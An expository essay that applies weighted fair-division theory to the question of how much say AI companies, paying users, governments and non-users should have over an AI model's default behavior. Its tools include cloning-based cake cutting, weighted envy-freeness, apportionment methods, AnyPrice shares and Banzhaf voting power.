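# Unequal entitlements in fair division and whose say counts over AI behavior

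## What an entitlement is and what a say over AI behavior could mean

Fair division is the study of how to split something valuable among parties who value its parts differently. Economists, mathematicians and computer scientists have worked on it since Hugo Steinhaus posed the problem in 1948. The simplest version gives every party an equal claim, but many real claims are unequal. *Cake-Cutting with Different Entitlements* (Segal-Halevi, 2018) gives two examples. In one, friends who contributed different sums to buy a vacation house want to divide its use in proportion to what each invested. In the other, a partnership dissolves and its land has to be divided between Alice, who held a 2/5 share, and George, who held 3/5.

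AI behavior raises a similar question. One model may answer millions of people, and somebody has to decide how it behaves when the company that trained it, its paying customers, governments, and people who never use it want different things. If some of them should have more say than others, how much more, and on what grounds? Fair-division theory has exact tools for honoring unequal claims once somebody has decided how large each claim is.

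### Dividing a cake 8 to 5

Theorists call the thing to be divided a cake, which stands for any resource, such as land or time, that people can cut anywhere and whose parts differ. A party's valuation assigns each piece a number, its worth to that party. Cseh and Fleiner (2017), in *The complexity of cake cutting with unequal shares*, treat valuations as private, so whoever runs the division learns them only by asking the parties to mark cuts and appraise pieces.

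An entitlement, or weight, is the fraction of the total that a party is owed. Write w<sub>i</sub> for the weight of party i; all the weights sum to 1. A division satisfies weighted proportionality if each party receives at least its weight's fraction of the total value, by its own valuation:

V<sub>i</sub>(X<sub>i</sub>) ≥ w<sub>i</sub> · V<sub>i</sub>(C)

Here C is the whole cake, X<sub>i</sub> is the piece that party i receives, and V<sub>i</sub> is that party's valuation. The condition compares the value Alice places on her piece with the value she places on the whole cake, so nobody has to compare Alice's enjoyment with George's.

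Suppose Alice is entitled to 8/13 of a cake and George to 5/13. The oldest way to divide it is cloning, which replaces Alice with 8 copies who share her valuation and George with 5 copies who share his. Each of the 13 copies is entitled to 1/13 of the cake. Any method for equal shares can then divide the cake among the copies, and Alice and George each get the pieces their copies received. Brandl and Mackenzie (2025), in *Dividing a cake for the irrationally entitled*, describe the division among the copies with a knife that moves from left to right. Each copy marks the point where the cake to the left is worth 1/13 of the total. The copy with the leftmost mark takes that piece and drops out, and the rest start again from the cut.

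For example, the cake could be a 13-kilometer strip of shore. Alice values every kilometer equally, at 1/13 of the total. George values the first kilometer, which has a jetty, at 2/13, the next ten together at 5/13, and the last two, which have a beach, at 6/13 together. George's copies mark off 1/13 at the half-kilometer point and Alice's at the one-kilometer point, so one of George's copies takes the first half kilometer and another takes the second. After that, George's copies need two kilometers to make up 1/13 while Alice's need only one, so her 8 copies win the next eight rounds and take everything from kilometer 1 to kilometer 9. George's three remaining copies split the rest. In total, Alice gets exactly 8/13 by her own valuation. George gets the first kilometer and the last four, worth 9/13 to him, well above the 5/13 he was owed.

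The method works for any valuations. A copy that has not yet won placed its mark at or beyond each cut, so it values each removed piece at no more than 1/13 of the whole. After k rounds, each of the 13 − k remaining copies therefore values what is left at (13 − k)/13 of the whole or more, which is enough for each to get its thirteenth.

Cloning is simple but inefficient. The 13 copies in this case answer 13 + 12 + … + 1 = 91 questions, while Cseh and Fleiner's procedure needs at most 8. Cloning can also leave the parties with scattered strips, since 13 copies may require 12 cuts. Segal-Halevi shows that two cuts are always enough for two parties.

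Using equal copies to represent entitlements also requires a common denominator. Brandl and Mackenzie imagine a will that divides an estate between a child and a grandchild so that the child's share equals the ratio of the grandchild's share to the child's. If x is the child's share, then x = (1 − x)/x, which makes x about 0.618, an irrational number that no finite set of equal copies can reproduce. Other procedures finish in such cases, but Brandl and Mackenzie prove that none can guarantee in advance a limit on the number of questions. Rounding the child's share to 8/13 reduces it by only about a quarter of one percent of the estate, so the practical loss is small.

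### Where the weights come from

The weights 8/13 and 5/13 are given as part of the problem, along with the parties, the goods and the valuations. Suksompong's review of the field, *Weighted Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, lists typical reasons for unequal weights: closer relatives have a stronger claim to an inheritance, larger investors to the use of a facility, and larger communities to a stock of supplies. Brandl and Mackenzie take the weights from a will, a prenuptial agreement or some other record of ownership.

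The theory therefore assumes that valuations are unknown and includes ingenious procedures for finding them out, but it assumes that weights are known, and no step of any procedure tests them. If a court swapped the two shares, the same procedure would divide the shore and provide the same guarantee for the new shares.

For wills and partnerships, this is a sensible division of labor. The law already determines who may leave land to whom, and partners agreed to their shares when they signed. (Cakes are also easier because they can be divided, whereas no division of a single indivisible item can satisfy two claimants.) No accepted document like a will or partnership agreement sets out who has a say over AI behavior. An AI company owns its model, but people disagree about whether ownership gives it authority over what the model does to others.

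### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Many proposals for AI ethics would have a system act on the combined views of society instead of its designers' own. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that society has no single combined view, because the result depends on three decisions: whom to count (standing), how to find out what each of them values (measurement), and how to merge the individual answers into one that can guide the system (aggregation).

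Baum's running example is a self-driving car that can go faster, which suits its occupants, or slower, which saves energy and suits nearly everyone else. If the car learns its default speed from its occupants, only they have standing. The result can also depend on how people's views are measured. If an environmentalist drives fast, a car that learns from her driving will too, but a car that asks her how people should drive will not. Each method has some claim to capture her real view.

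When people's views are aggregated, a weight sets how much each person's view counts. "One individual, one vote" weights everyone equally. The United States Senate has two members per state whatever the population, which gives residents of small states more representation per head. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, so the people who engaged most shaped it most, a weighting Baum calls "vote early and often". Tay soon began posting obscenities. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) also contrasts elections, where each voter generally counts once, with markets, where the values of wealthier people can count for more.

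The three decisions overlap, however. A group that has standing but a weight of zero is no better off than a group without standing. A designer who measures people's values by their purchases has already weighted people by their money, whatever formula then combines those values. Finding the weights in a real system therefore requires examining all three decisions.

Baum also holds that designers must make these choices themselves, at the start, because a system told to work out the right procedure needs some procedure for doing so. He compares this to women's suffrage, which came about in the United States and elsewhere when men voted for it. Kevin Baum (a different author) and Slavkovik reach a similar conclusion in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025), that collecting people's preferences moves the moral choices elsewhere but doesn't remove them. The point in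 both papers is that someone chooses the weights, and that the common ideal that people "should have a say in decisions that affect them" doesn't specify how much say they should have. Neither paper shows that every choice of weights is equally good.

### Four things called a weight

A proposal might give the AI company a weight of 40, paying users 30, governments 20, and non-users 10. Non-users are people the system affects who neither instruct it nor pay for it. The numbers are arbitrary.

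Choosing this list already settles some questions about who has standing. People with free accounts fit nowhere on it, because they give instructions but pay nothing, and future generations are also missing. The list also assigns weights to blocs rather than individuals, so if there were ten non-users for every paying user, each paying user would carry thirty times the weight of each non-user.

What the numbers do depends on what "weight" means, and the word has at least four meanings.

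**A share of a divisible good.** Suppose the company sets aside 100 hours of computing time for the four groups to use as they like. Then 40, 30, 20 and 10 hours is a natural division, and if some hours are more useful than others, weighted proportionality determines what each group is entitled to. Each group can use its hours without affecting the others' hours. But a model has one default behavior for everybody, so non-users can't be given a tenth of it.

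**A number of votes.** Suppose instead that the groups cast 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes on a new default that lets the system act faster for its users, with fewer checks on how it affects outsiders. The company and the paying users each gain 1 unit of welfare from it, governments are unaffected, and non-users lose 10 units. If governments abstain, the proposal passes by 70 votes to 10. Votes record which side a group is on, but not how much the outcome matters to it. A group with a tenth of the votes also doesn't necessarily decide a tenth of the outcomes. How often its vote changes the result is called its voting power, which can differ from its share of the votes.

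**A multiplier on welfare.** If the same weights are applied to the gains and losses, the total is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.3. The proposal fails because the loss to the group with the smallest weight outweighs the other groups' gains. Unlike weighted proportionality, this calculation needs a common scale for the welfare of different groups. The result also depends on where the weight enters the formula. Suppose the groups are dividing 100 identical computing hours and each one's welfare is the number of hours it gets. Maximizing the weighted sum would give every hour to the company, because it has the largest weight. Suksompong describes an alternative, weighted Nash welfare, which raises each party's welfare to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Maximizing that product gives the groups 40, 30, 20 and 10 hours. In this special case, each group's weight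 on welfare matches its share of the good, which may be one reason people confuse the two.

An entitlement could mean **a place in a priority order**, where the higher-ranked party wins every conflict. The company ranks first and supports the proposal, so it passes, and it would still pass if non-users lost a thousand units. Only the ranking matters, so entitlements of 40, 30, 20 and 10 give the same result as 70, 20, 7 and 3.

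OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a priority order already in use, the "Chain of Command" at the core of the company's public rules for how its models should behave. Instructions can come from OpenAI, from developers (business customers that build products on its models), and from users. Every rule and instruction has an authority level, and in a conflict the model should follow the higher one. The ranking applies to instructions more than to parties. No developer can override the hard rule against helping a user make a bomb, but a user who asks for a mocking roast should generally get one, because OpenAI gives its own policy against abuse less authority than such a request. OpenAI therefore holds the most authority and gives developers and users some control within limits it sets.

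Baum and Slavkovik formally make a similar distinction between choice aggregation, which starts from people's rankings of the options and returns a collective choice, and value aggregation, which merges welfare, fairness or other values into one assessment. Votes belong to choice aggregation, multipliers belong to value aggregation, and priority orders can appear in either. So a statement that non-users should have "10 percent of the weight" is incomplete until its author says which kind of weight is meant, and whether the invented proposal above passes depends on the answer.

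### Say and consideration

A party that is given weight may have a say or may only receive consideration. It has a say if it can change what an AI system does, whether by instruction, vote, payment or feedback. It only receives consideration if its interests are taken into account but it has no such power. In most families, for example, young children receive a lot of consideration but have little say.

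One stated goal of OpenAI's rules is to prevent serious harm "to users or others", so a bystander's safety can limit what a model will do. But the bystander gives the model no instructions and has no level in the Chain of Command. OpenAI invites public feedback and says it has made many changes to the rules in response. This gives some say to people who know about it, including non-users, but OpenAI's staff approve the final text.

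A say and consideration also require different evidence. Giving people a say requires knowing what they want, while considering them requires knowing what is good for them. Baum's later paper points out that these can differ, because people do not always value what benefits them. If a group has consideration but no say, someone else must therefore estimate its interests. This is unavoidable for some groups, such as cows, which cannot answer questions about what they want, and future people, who do not yet exist. Baum's earlier paper suggests that a proxy may have to represent them, which raises the question of who chooses the proxy.

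Living adults who don't use a product, by contrast, could speak for themselves. The 10 assigned to non-users could mean ten votes cast by people they had chosen, or a rule that the company's engineers multiply estimated harm to non-users by 0.1. With votes, non-users can object to harms that the company overlooked, which would count for nothing under the engineers' rule, whatever the multiplier.

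## What fair division guarantees once the weights are fixed

Suppose the AI company, the paying users, the governments and the non-users all accept the weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10 from the invented proposal above, and must share four equal seats on a panel that reviews changes to a model's default behavior. Their exact shares are 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 seats. Seats can't be split, so the parties have to round these shares. One established method gives each party one seat. Another gives the company two seats, the paying users and governments one each, and the non-users none, so agreeing on the weights does not settle whether the smallest party sits on the panel.

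Most recent work on unequal entitlements concerns goods that can't be divided, such as seats, ministries or the jewelry in an estate. With these goods, the same weights can support several incompatible divisions, a difficulty that doesn't arise with a divisible good such as cake.

### Weighted envy-freeness

Weighted proportionality compares a party's bundle with the whole collection. A stricter standard compares it with every other party's bundle. Chakraborty, Igarashi and colleagues (2019), in *Weighted Envy-Freeness in Indivisible Item Allocation*, introduce it with a facility that three investors paid for, Alice contributing 3/5 of the cost and Bob and Charlie 1/5 each. Alice can expect her time in the facility to be worth at least three times as much to her as Bob's time would be, or Charlie's. A division satisfies weighted envy-freeness if, for every pair of parties i and j,

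V<sub>i</sub>(X<sub>i</sub>) / w<sub>i</sub> ≥ V<sub>i</sub>(X<sub>j</sub>) / w<sub>j</sub>

Party i has weighted envy toward party j if, by i's own valuation, j's bundle is worth more per unit of j's weight than i's bundle is per unit of i's weight. A party can have weighted envy even if it would not want to swap bundles. Suppose two parties with weights 3 and 1 split three identical items, and the heavier party gets two. The heavier party has 2/3 of an item per unit of weight and the lighter party has one, so the heavier party has weighted envy, yet it would lose by trading bundles.

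Except where noted, the results below assume that a bundle is worth the sum of its items. Weighted envy-freeness then implies weighted proportionality. Under weighted envy-freeness, party i values each party j's bundle at no more than w<sub>j</sub>/w<sub>i</sub> times its own. Because the weights sum to 1, adding these bounds over all j shows that party i values the whole collection at no more than V<sub>i</sub>(X<sub>i</sub>)/w<sub>i</sub>. Party i therefore values its own bundle at no less than a fraction w<sub>i</sub> of the total.

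A weighted envy-free division always exists for divisible goods, but it may not exist for whole items. If the items are identical, like the seats, weighted envy-freeness requires each party's number of items to be exactly proportional to its weight. For the four parties above, the number of seats on the panel would have to be a multiple of ten.

### How much envy to allow

With equal weights, the usual remedy is to tolerate envy that would disappear if one item were removed from the envied bundle. Chakraborty, Igarashi and colleagues extended this to unequal weights as weighted envy-freeness up to one item, or WEF1. They also pointed out that removing one item may do little to reduce envy of a party with a large weight. If the weights are 1 and 100, removing an item worth 1 from the heavier party's bundle lowers the bundle's value per unit of weight by only 0.01. If there are only two identical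 items and the heavier party takes both, it still has one after the removal, while the lighter party has none. WEF1 therefore requires each party to get one item, even though their weights differ by a factor of 100.

Another remedy is to imagine adding a copy of the item to the envious party's bundle. Under that test, the party with the smaller weight has no complaint about getting nothing until the party with the larger weight holds more than 100 items.

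Chakraborty, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong (2021), in *Weighted Fairness Notions for Indivisible Items Revisited*, treat these two tests as the ends of a continuous family, which they call WEF(x, 1−x), with x anywhere from 0 to 1. For every pair of parties i and j, either there is no weighted envy or some item g in j's bundle satisfies

(V<sub>i</sub>(X<sub>i</sub>) + (1 − x) · V<sub>i</sub>(g)) / w<sub>i</sub> ≥ (V<sub>i</sub>(X<sub>j</sub>) − x · V<sub>i</sub>(g)) / w<sub>j</sub>

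The test takes a fraction x of the item's value away from the other bundle and adds the remaining fraction to party i's own. Setting x = 1 gives WEF1. Rearranged, the condition limits party i's weighted envy to

((1 − x)/w<sub>i</sub> + x/w<sub>j</sub>) · V<sub>i</sub>(g)

If the two weights are equal, x has no effect and every standard in the family is the same. If party i is the lighter one, 1/w<sub>i</sub> is the larger of the two fractions, so a higher x lowers the limit on party i's envy. Higher values of x therefore protect small parties more and large parties less.

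### Taking turns

For any single value of x, a division that meets the standard always exists, and the procedure for finding one is simple enough to run by hand. The parties take turns choosing their favorite remaining item. The next pick goes to the party with the smallest value of

(t + 1 − x) / w

where t is the number of items it has picked so far.

To see why this works, suppose party j has just made its t<sub>j</sub>-th pick. Before that pick it held t<sub>j</sub> − 1 items and had the smallest ratio, so (t<sub>j</sub> − x)/w<sub>j</sub> was no larger than (t<sub>i</sub> + 1 − x)/w<sub>i</sub>, where t<sub>i</sub> is the number of items party i holds. If party i values all items equally, this inequality is the WEF(x, 1−x) condition. The inequality holds after every pick, and party i always takes the best item left, so the guarantee extends to items of different values.

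The order of turns depends only on the weights, so the parties can know it in advance, and they reveal nothing about their valuations beyond their picks. Northern Ireland and Denmark have used such sequences to distribute ministries, according to *Picking Sequences and Monotonicity in Weighted Fair Division* (Chakraborty, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong, 2021). The proofs assume that parties never pass over a favorite for tactical reasons.

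Applied to the four panel seats, the rule gives these results:

| Party | Weight | Exact share | Seats at x = 1 | Seats at x = 1/2 | Seats at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | 40 | 1.6 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Paying users | 30 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Governments | 20 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Non-users | 10 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At x = 1 the ratio is t/w, which is zero for any party without a seat, so everyone gets one seat before anyone gets two. At x = 0 the ratio is (t + 1)/w, so the company starts at 1/40, paying users at 1/30, governments at 1/20 and non-users at 1/10. The company picks first, which moves its ratio to 2/40, and paying users pick second. The company and governments are then tied at 1/20 and take the last two seats in either order, leaving non-users with none. When x rises above 2/3, non-users get a seat in place of the company's second, because 2/3 is where the company's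 ratio after one seat, (2 − x)/40, equals the non-users' ratio with none, (1 − x)/10.

No division of the panel's seats satisfies both x = 1 and x = 0. At x = 1, a party without a seat would envy any party with two, even after one of the two was removed, so only the 1, 1, 1, 1 division qualifies. That division fails at x = 0 because the company would envy the non-users even with an imaginary extra seat. It would have 2 seats for a weight of 40, while they have 1 for a weight of 10.

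Values of x that are closer together can also conflict. Suppose two parties with weights 1 and 100 divide 55 identical items, so that the lighter party's exact share is about 0.54 of an item. At x = 0.5, the lighter party must receive at least one item. If it received none, it would have 0.5 per unit of weight after the test adds half an item, less than the heavier party's 54.5/100 = 0.545. At x = 0.4, the lighter party must receive nothing. If it received one item, the heavier party would have (54 + 0.6)/100 = 0.546 per unit of weight, less than the lighter party's 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Chakraborty, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong prove that any two different values of x conflict in some case, even if envy-freeness is relaxed to proportionality.

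In effect, x sets the point at which a fraction rounds up. The weights don't determine that point, so the parties have to agree on it separately.

### Adams, Webster and Jefferson

Legislatures have long faced the same question, known as apportionment, when they allot seats to states or parties. Three traditional methods, named after the American statesmen John Quincy Adams, Daniel Webster and Thomas Jefferson, correspond to x = 1, x = 1/2 and x = 0. Adams's method tends to favor small parties and Jefferson's large ones.

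Webster's method has the best claim to neutrality. Chakraborty, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong recommend x = 1/2, which corresponds to Webster's method, as a natural middle ground because Webster's is the only unbiased apportionment method under several definitions of bias. That is a good reason to prefer it when there are many seats or seats are divided repeatedly. It is a weaker reason for a small party facing a single division of four seats, since an unbiased method can still give that party none.

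Nearly everyone accepts that each party should receive its exact share rounded either down (its lower quota) or up (its upper quota), and this requirement might narrow the choice. On the panel it excludes neither 1, 1, 1, 1 nor 2, 1, 1, 0, but in other cases it excludes both ends of the family. With three seats and weights in the ratio 4 to 1 to 1, the exact shares are 2, 1/2 and 1/2. At x = 1 the result is 1, 1, 1, which gives the largest party less than its share of 2, and at x = 0 it is 3, 0, 0, which gives it more. Only x = 0 guarantees every party at least its lower quota, and only x = 1 guarantees that no party exceeds its upper quota.

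The same paper proposes a rule that respects both quotas whenever the items are identical. The weighted egalitarian rule subtracts each party's share of the total weight from the fraction of the total value it receives, then makes the lowest difference as high as possible. With three seats and weights of 4, 1 and 1, it gives the largest party two seats and one of the small parties the third.

On the four-seat panel, the rule gives non-users no seat, which leaves them 10 percentage points short of their entitlement. If each of the four parties had one seat, the company would be 15 points short. As a fraction of entitlement, the non-users' shortfall is larger, because they lose all of theirs and the company would lose only three-eighths of its own. But measuring shortfalls this way has a worse consequence. When two parties compete for a single item, whichever misses it loses its whole entitlement,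 so the two are tied, and the rule then gives the item to the party with the smaller weight.

Chakraborty, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong show that when items differ in value, a party can get a less valuable bundle because its weight has increased, under the methods of Adams, Webster and Jefferson. This can happen only with three or more parties. The larger weight changes the order of turns, which changes what the others take. A party that bargains for a larger weight therefore cannot be sure that it will benefit.

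### Guarantees a party can work out from its own valuation

Another approach guarantees each party a bundle worth at least some threshold, called its share. For equal claims, the standard threshold is the maximin share, which is the most a party can guarantee itself if it divides the items into as many bundles as there are parties and receives the worst one. This fails for unequal claims. With ten identical items and entitlements of 9/10 and 1/10, the party entitled to 9/10 would split the items five and five, so its share would be only five items.

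The weighted maximin share tries to repair this by scaling the imagined bundles to the parties' weights:

WMMS<sub>i</sub> = max over divisions Z of min over parties j of (w<sub>i</sub>/w<sub>j</sub>) · V<sub>i</sub>(Z<sub>j</sub>)

*Fair-Share Allocations for Agents with Arbitrary Entitlements* (Babaioff, Ezra and Feige, 2021) gives an example in which this formula fails badly. Suppose one party is entitled to 99 percent of 100 equally valuable items, and 100 other parties share the remaining 1 percent. With 101 parties and 100 items, every division leaves someone with nothing, so the minimum is always zero and the formula guarantees the 99 percent holder nothing. If a single party held the remaining 1 percent, the same formula would guarantee the large holder 99 items. The guarantee thus depends on how the others split the remaining 1 percent, which has no obvious bearing on what the large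 holder is owed.

The threshold can also be too high to meet. In some cases with n parties, every division leaves someone with at most 1/n of their weighted maximin share.

Babaioff and colleagues propose the AnyPrice share instead. A party's entitlement becomes its budget. An imaginary opponent sets prices for the items, which must total 1, and the party buys the best bundle it can afford. Its AnyPrice share is the value it can be sure of however the opponent sets the prices:

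APS<sub>i</sub> = min over prices p of max over bundles S with p(S) ≤ w<sub>i</sub> of V<sub>i</sub>(S)

Their example has five items, worth 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0 to a party with an entitlement of 2/5. If the item worth 2 costs no more than 2/5, the party can buy it. If it costs more, less than 3/5 remains for the three items worth 1, so the two cheapest of them together cost less than 2/5 and the party can buy both. Either way it gets at least 2. The opponent can prevent it from getting more by pricing every item at a fifth of its value, since a budget of 2/5 then buys exactly 2. The AnyPrice share is therefore 2.

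The 99 percent holder does much better by this measure. The most expensive of 100 items costs at least 1/100, so a budget of 99/100 is always enough to buy the other 99, no matter how many parties share the remaining 1 percent.

The AnyPrice share can guarantee a small party nothing. If the four panel seats are priced at 1/4 each, neither governments (budget 0.2) nor non-users (budget 0.1) can afford one, so both have an AnyPrice share of zero. Chakraborty, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong give a starker example. Two items are worth 40 and 60 to both parties, whose entitlements are 0.4 and 0.6. Giving the first item to the smaller party and the second to the larger would match the entitlements exactly. But if each item is priced at 1/2, the smaller party can afford neither, so the AnyPrice standard also accepts giving both to the larger party.

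Two parties can always both receive their full AnyPrice shares, but for three or more this is sometimes impossible, even with equal entitlements. Babaioff and colleagues prove that every party can always receive at least 3/5 of its share, or 1/(2 − w) of it if that is more, where w is the party's weight. A party with a weight of 0.4 is therefore guaranteed at least 62.5 percent of its share. The proof uses a bidding game in which each party's entitlement is its budget. In each round, the highest bidder takes as many items as it wants and can afford, paying its bid for each one. Each party has a strategy that secures its guaranteed fraction however the others bid.

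*Fair Share Allocations for Almost All Agents* (Ezra and Garbuz, 2026) still cites 3/5 of the AnyPrice share as the guarantee for arbitrary entitlements. It also reports a case with four equally entitled parties in which every division leaves somebody with at most 20/21 of their maximin share. When entitlements are equal, the AnyPrice share is never smaller than the maximin share, so the best possible guarantee is between 3/5 and 20/21 of the AnyPrice share.

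Their own theorem gives every party its exact AnyPrice share if a fraction ε ≤ 1/2 of the total entitlement goes unclaimed and no party's entitlement exceeds ε²/(2048 log(8/ε)). That limit is about 1/23,000 of the total when half goes unclaimed, and about 1/900,000 when a tenth does. The theorem could cover very large populations in which each person has a tiny claim, but it does not apply to a panel of four blocs. Future proofs may raise the limit, though Ezra and Garbuz show that it cannot exceed 13ε for small ε.

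Parties that disagree about which share to use can still divide the goods. A share is feasible if there is always a division that gives every party at least that much. Babaioff and Feige (2024), in *Share-Based Fairness for Arbitrary Entitlements*, prove that if each party chooses its own feasible share, some division gives every party at least half of what it chose, although half is a weak guarantee.

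### Maximizing weighted Nash welfare

Maximizing weighted Nash welfare, the product introduced in the previous section, divided 100 identical computing hours exactly in proportion to the weights. When items can't be split, the weights may have almost no effect on the division.

Babaioff and colleagues describe three parties dividing three items. Two of the items are good, worth 1 to everyone. The third item is worth nothing to the first two parties and a tiny amount to the third party. If the third party gets a good item, at least one of the others gets nothing of value, and the product of the three parties' values is zero. The product is above zero only if the first two parties each get a good item and the third party gets the third item. This holds even if the third party's entitlement is 98 percent, so the party with the largest entitlement gets the item it likes least.

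Maximizing weighted Nash welfare gives each of the four parties one seat on the panel, whatever their positive weights, because any division that leaves a party without a seat has a product of zero. Chakraborty, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong show that for every x, this rule violates WEF(x, 1−x) in some cases.

Still, the rule's result is always Pareto optimal, meaning that no other division of the items would help someone without hurting someone else. It also meets a weaker version of WEF1, in which either removing an item from the envied bundle or adding a copy of it to the envious party's bundle may end the envy. And a party never does worse when its weight increases, which isn't true of any picking sequence that Chakraborty, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong compare. These are good reasons to use the rule when there are plenty of items, but when items are scarce, it puts giving everyone something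 ahead of respecting the entitlements.

### Large and varied collections

Many of the failures above involve few items or identical ones. In *Asymptotic Analysis of Weighted Fair Division*, Manurangsi, Suksompong and Yokoyama (2025) study how often exact fairness is possible when each party's value for each item is an independent random draw between 0 and 1. If no weight is more than a fixed multiple of another, a weighted envy-free division almost certainly exists once the number of items grows in proportion to n log n / log log n, where n is the number of parties, and the picking rule with x = 1 finds it.

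Weighted proportionality needs fewer items, about n/(1 − μ), where μ is the average value of an item. This threshold comes from the case where a few heavy parties hold nearly all the weight. Each light party still needs at least one item, which uses up nearly n items. The heavy parties need nearly all the value of the m items, about μm, and since no item is worth more than 1, they need at least about μm items. Together these require roughly m ≥ n + μm, which gives the threshold. When the average value is 1/2, that is about two items per party, whereas one per party is enough when the weights are equal.

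For two parties whose weights are in the ratio r to 1, the number of items has to be large compared with the square root of r. The lighter party must get at least one item, but the heavier party can give up only about 1/r of the total value. Having more items makes it more likely that one is nearly worthless to the heavier party.

*Designing Truthful Mechanisms for Asymptotic Fair Division* (Garg, Narayan and Shen, 2025) gives a procedure that does not assume parties report their values sincerely. It turns each party's reported values into bids, then assigns each item at random, with probabilities roughly proportional to the bids. No party can raise the expected value of its bundle by misreporting, and with n parties and about n log n items, the outcome is almost certainly envy-free. The result extends to unequal weights, including cases where one party, such as a government agency, holds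 a constant fraction of the total weight.

These findings are encouraging for an estate of varied belongings, but they do not carry over to panel seats. Garg and colleagues assume that any two parties disagree noticeably about what typical items are worth, and they have nothing to disagree about when the seats are identical.

### Goods and chores together

Some divisions include burdens as well as benefits. Panel members might have to share out the drafting of reports along with the seats, and one party may welcome a task that another dreads. In these cases, WEF1 allows the hypothetical removal of either a good from the envied party's bundle or a chore from the envious party's own.

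Researchers already knew that WEF1 divisions always exist for goods alone and for chores alone. For mixtures of the two, the question stayed open for three or more parties with unequal weights until September 2026. That month, *Almost Envy-Freeness for Additive Mixed Manna with Entitlements* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) and *Weighted Fair Division of Indivisible Mixed Manna* (Teh, 2026) independently proved that a WEF1 division always exists and gave fast methods for finding one. Both methods first group chores with goods in packages that at least one party would accept, then use picking sequences to distribute the packages and any leftover chores. The packages need careful construction because, if a party envies a whole package, removing one item from it must be enough to end the envy.

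Fairness of this kind can greatly reduce total welfare. Teh describes two parties with equal weights, 27 ordinary goods, 26 ordinary chores and one special good. The first party values each ordinary good at 2/3 and each chore at −2/3. The second values them at 1/3 and −1/3, and the special good at 2/3. Total welfare is highest, at 10, if the first party takes all the ordinary goods and the second takes all the chores and the special good. The best WEF1 division reaches only 5/3, and the gap grows without limit as the numbers of goods and chores rise. But the welfare-maximizing division leaves the first party at 18 and the second at −8, so much of the loss here comes from not giving all the chores to one party.

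Whether WEF1 is always compatible with efficiency depends on the kind of items. For goods, Chakraborty, Igarashi and colleagues proved that some division is both WEF1 and Pareto optimal. For chores, Mahara (2025) proved a stronger result in *Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores*, that some WEF1 division cannot be improved on even by divisions that split items into fractions. For mixtures of goods and chores, Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *When One Good Is Not Enough*, found a case with four items and three parties with equal weights in which no WEF1 division is efficient in this stronger sense. Lin and colleagues show that this efficiency becomes achievable if the test for envy allows one item to be moved from one bundle to the other, changing the value of both. Nobody yet knows whether WEF1 and ordinary Pareto optimality are always compatible for mixtures, even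 when all weights are equal.

Two other gaps concern only goods. In 2021 Chakraborty, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong left open whether Pareto optimality is compatible with values of x below 1, so the efficiency result for WEF1 covered only the end of the family that most favors small parties. A stricter standard requires envy to vanish after the removal of any item, even the least valuable. *Understanding EFX Allocations* (2025) reports that strong negative results exist for this standard when weights differ, but proves that it can be met when each party values every item at either 0 or 1.

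### Drawing lots

Randomizing the allocation avoids the need to choose x. Lin and colleagues prove that any mixture of goods and chores has a lottery that is exactly weighted envy-free on average and whose every possible outcome passes the one-transfer test. No lottery can always do better within the family of tests they consider, even for goods alone.

A simple lottery of this kind can allocate the panel seats. With probability 2/5, each party gets one seat. With probability 2/5, they get 2, 1, 1 and 0 seats, and with probability 1/5, the company and paying users get two seats each. On average, the parties receive 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 seats, which are exactly their shares.

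If the panel serves a single term, non-users still face a 60 percent chance of having no seat. If it is reappointed every year, the parties could replace the draw with a five-year rotation that uses two of the three divisions for two years each and the third for one year. Non-users would then hold one of the four seats in two years out of every five and have no part in the panel's decisions in the other three.

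## How a weight turns into influence over a shared decision

A model has one default for everybody, so most of what a panel decides can't rotate the way its seats can. Business customers and users can adjust parts of that default, within the limits of the AI company's priority order. For the parts they can't adjust, a weight of 30 percent has to mean influence over a single choice.

Voting, adding up welfare and bargaining can all convert weights into influence. If the AI company, paying users, governments and non-users have weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10, the same proposal can pass under one method and fail under another.

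### Votes

Suppose the parties cast 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes, and a new default needs 51 to pass. The Banzhaf index is a common measure of voting power. To compute it, list every coalition with enough votes to win and mark the members it can't afford to lose. A party's index is its share of all the marks:

β<sub>i</sub> = s<sub>i</sub> / (s<sub>1</sub> + … + s<sub>n</sub>)

Here s<sub>i</sub> is the number of winning coalitions that would lose without party i. Seven coalitions can win:

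| Winning coalition | Votes | Members it can't lose |
|---|---|---|
| Company, users | 70 | Company, users |
| Company, governments | 60 | Company, governments |
| Company, users, governments | 90 | Company |
| Company, users, non-users | 80 | Company, users |
| Company, governments, non-users | 70 | Company, governments |
| Users, governments, non-users | 60 | Users, governments, non-users |
| All four | 100 | None |

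The company has 5 of the 12 marks, paying users 3, governments 3 and non-users 1. Users have 50% more votes than governments but no more power. Their extra ten votes never matter because either group can form a majority with the company, while users and governments can't form one on their own.

If a proposal needs 61 votes, two of these coalitions no longer win: the company with governments, and the other three parties without the company. The company now has a veto, and governments drop from the users' level of power to that of non-users, who have half as many votes. Raising the threshold further changes the index again:

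| Votes needed | AI company | Paying users | Governments | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 5/12 | 3/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 |
| 61 | 5/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| 71 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 81 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 91 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

With a threshold of 81, the three larger parties must all agree, and they never need the non-users. With a threshold of 91, all four parties must agree, so they have equal power. The threshold therefore affects a party's power at least as much as its votes do.

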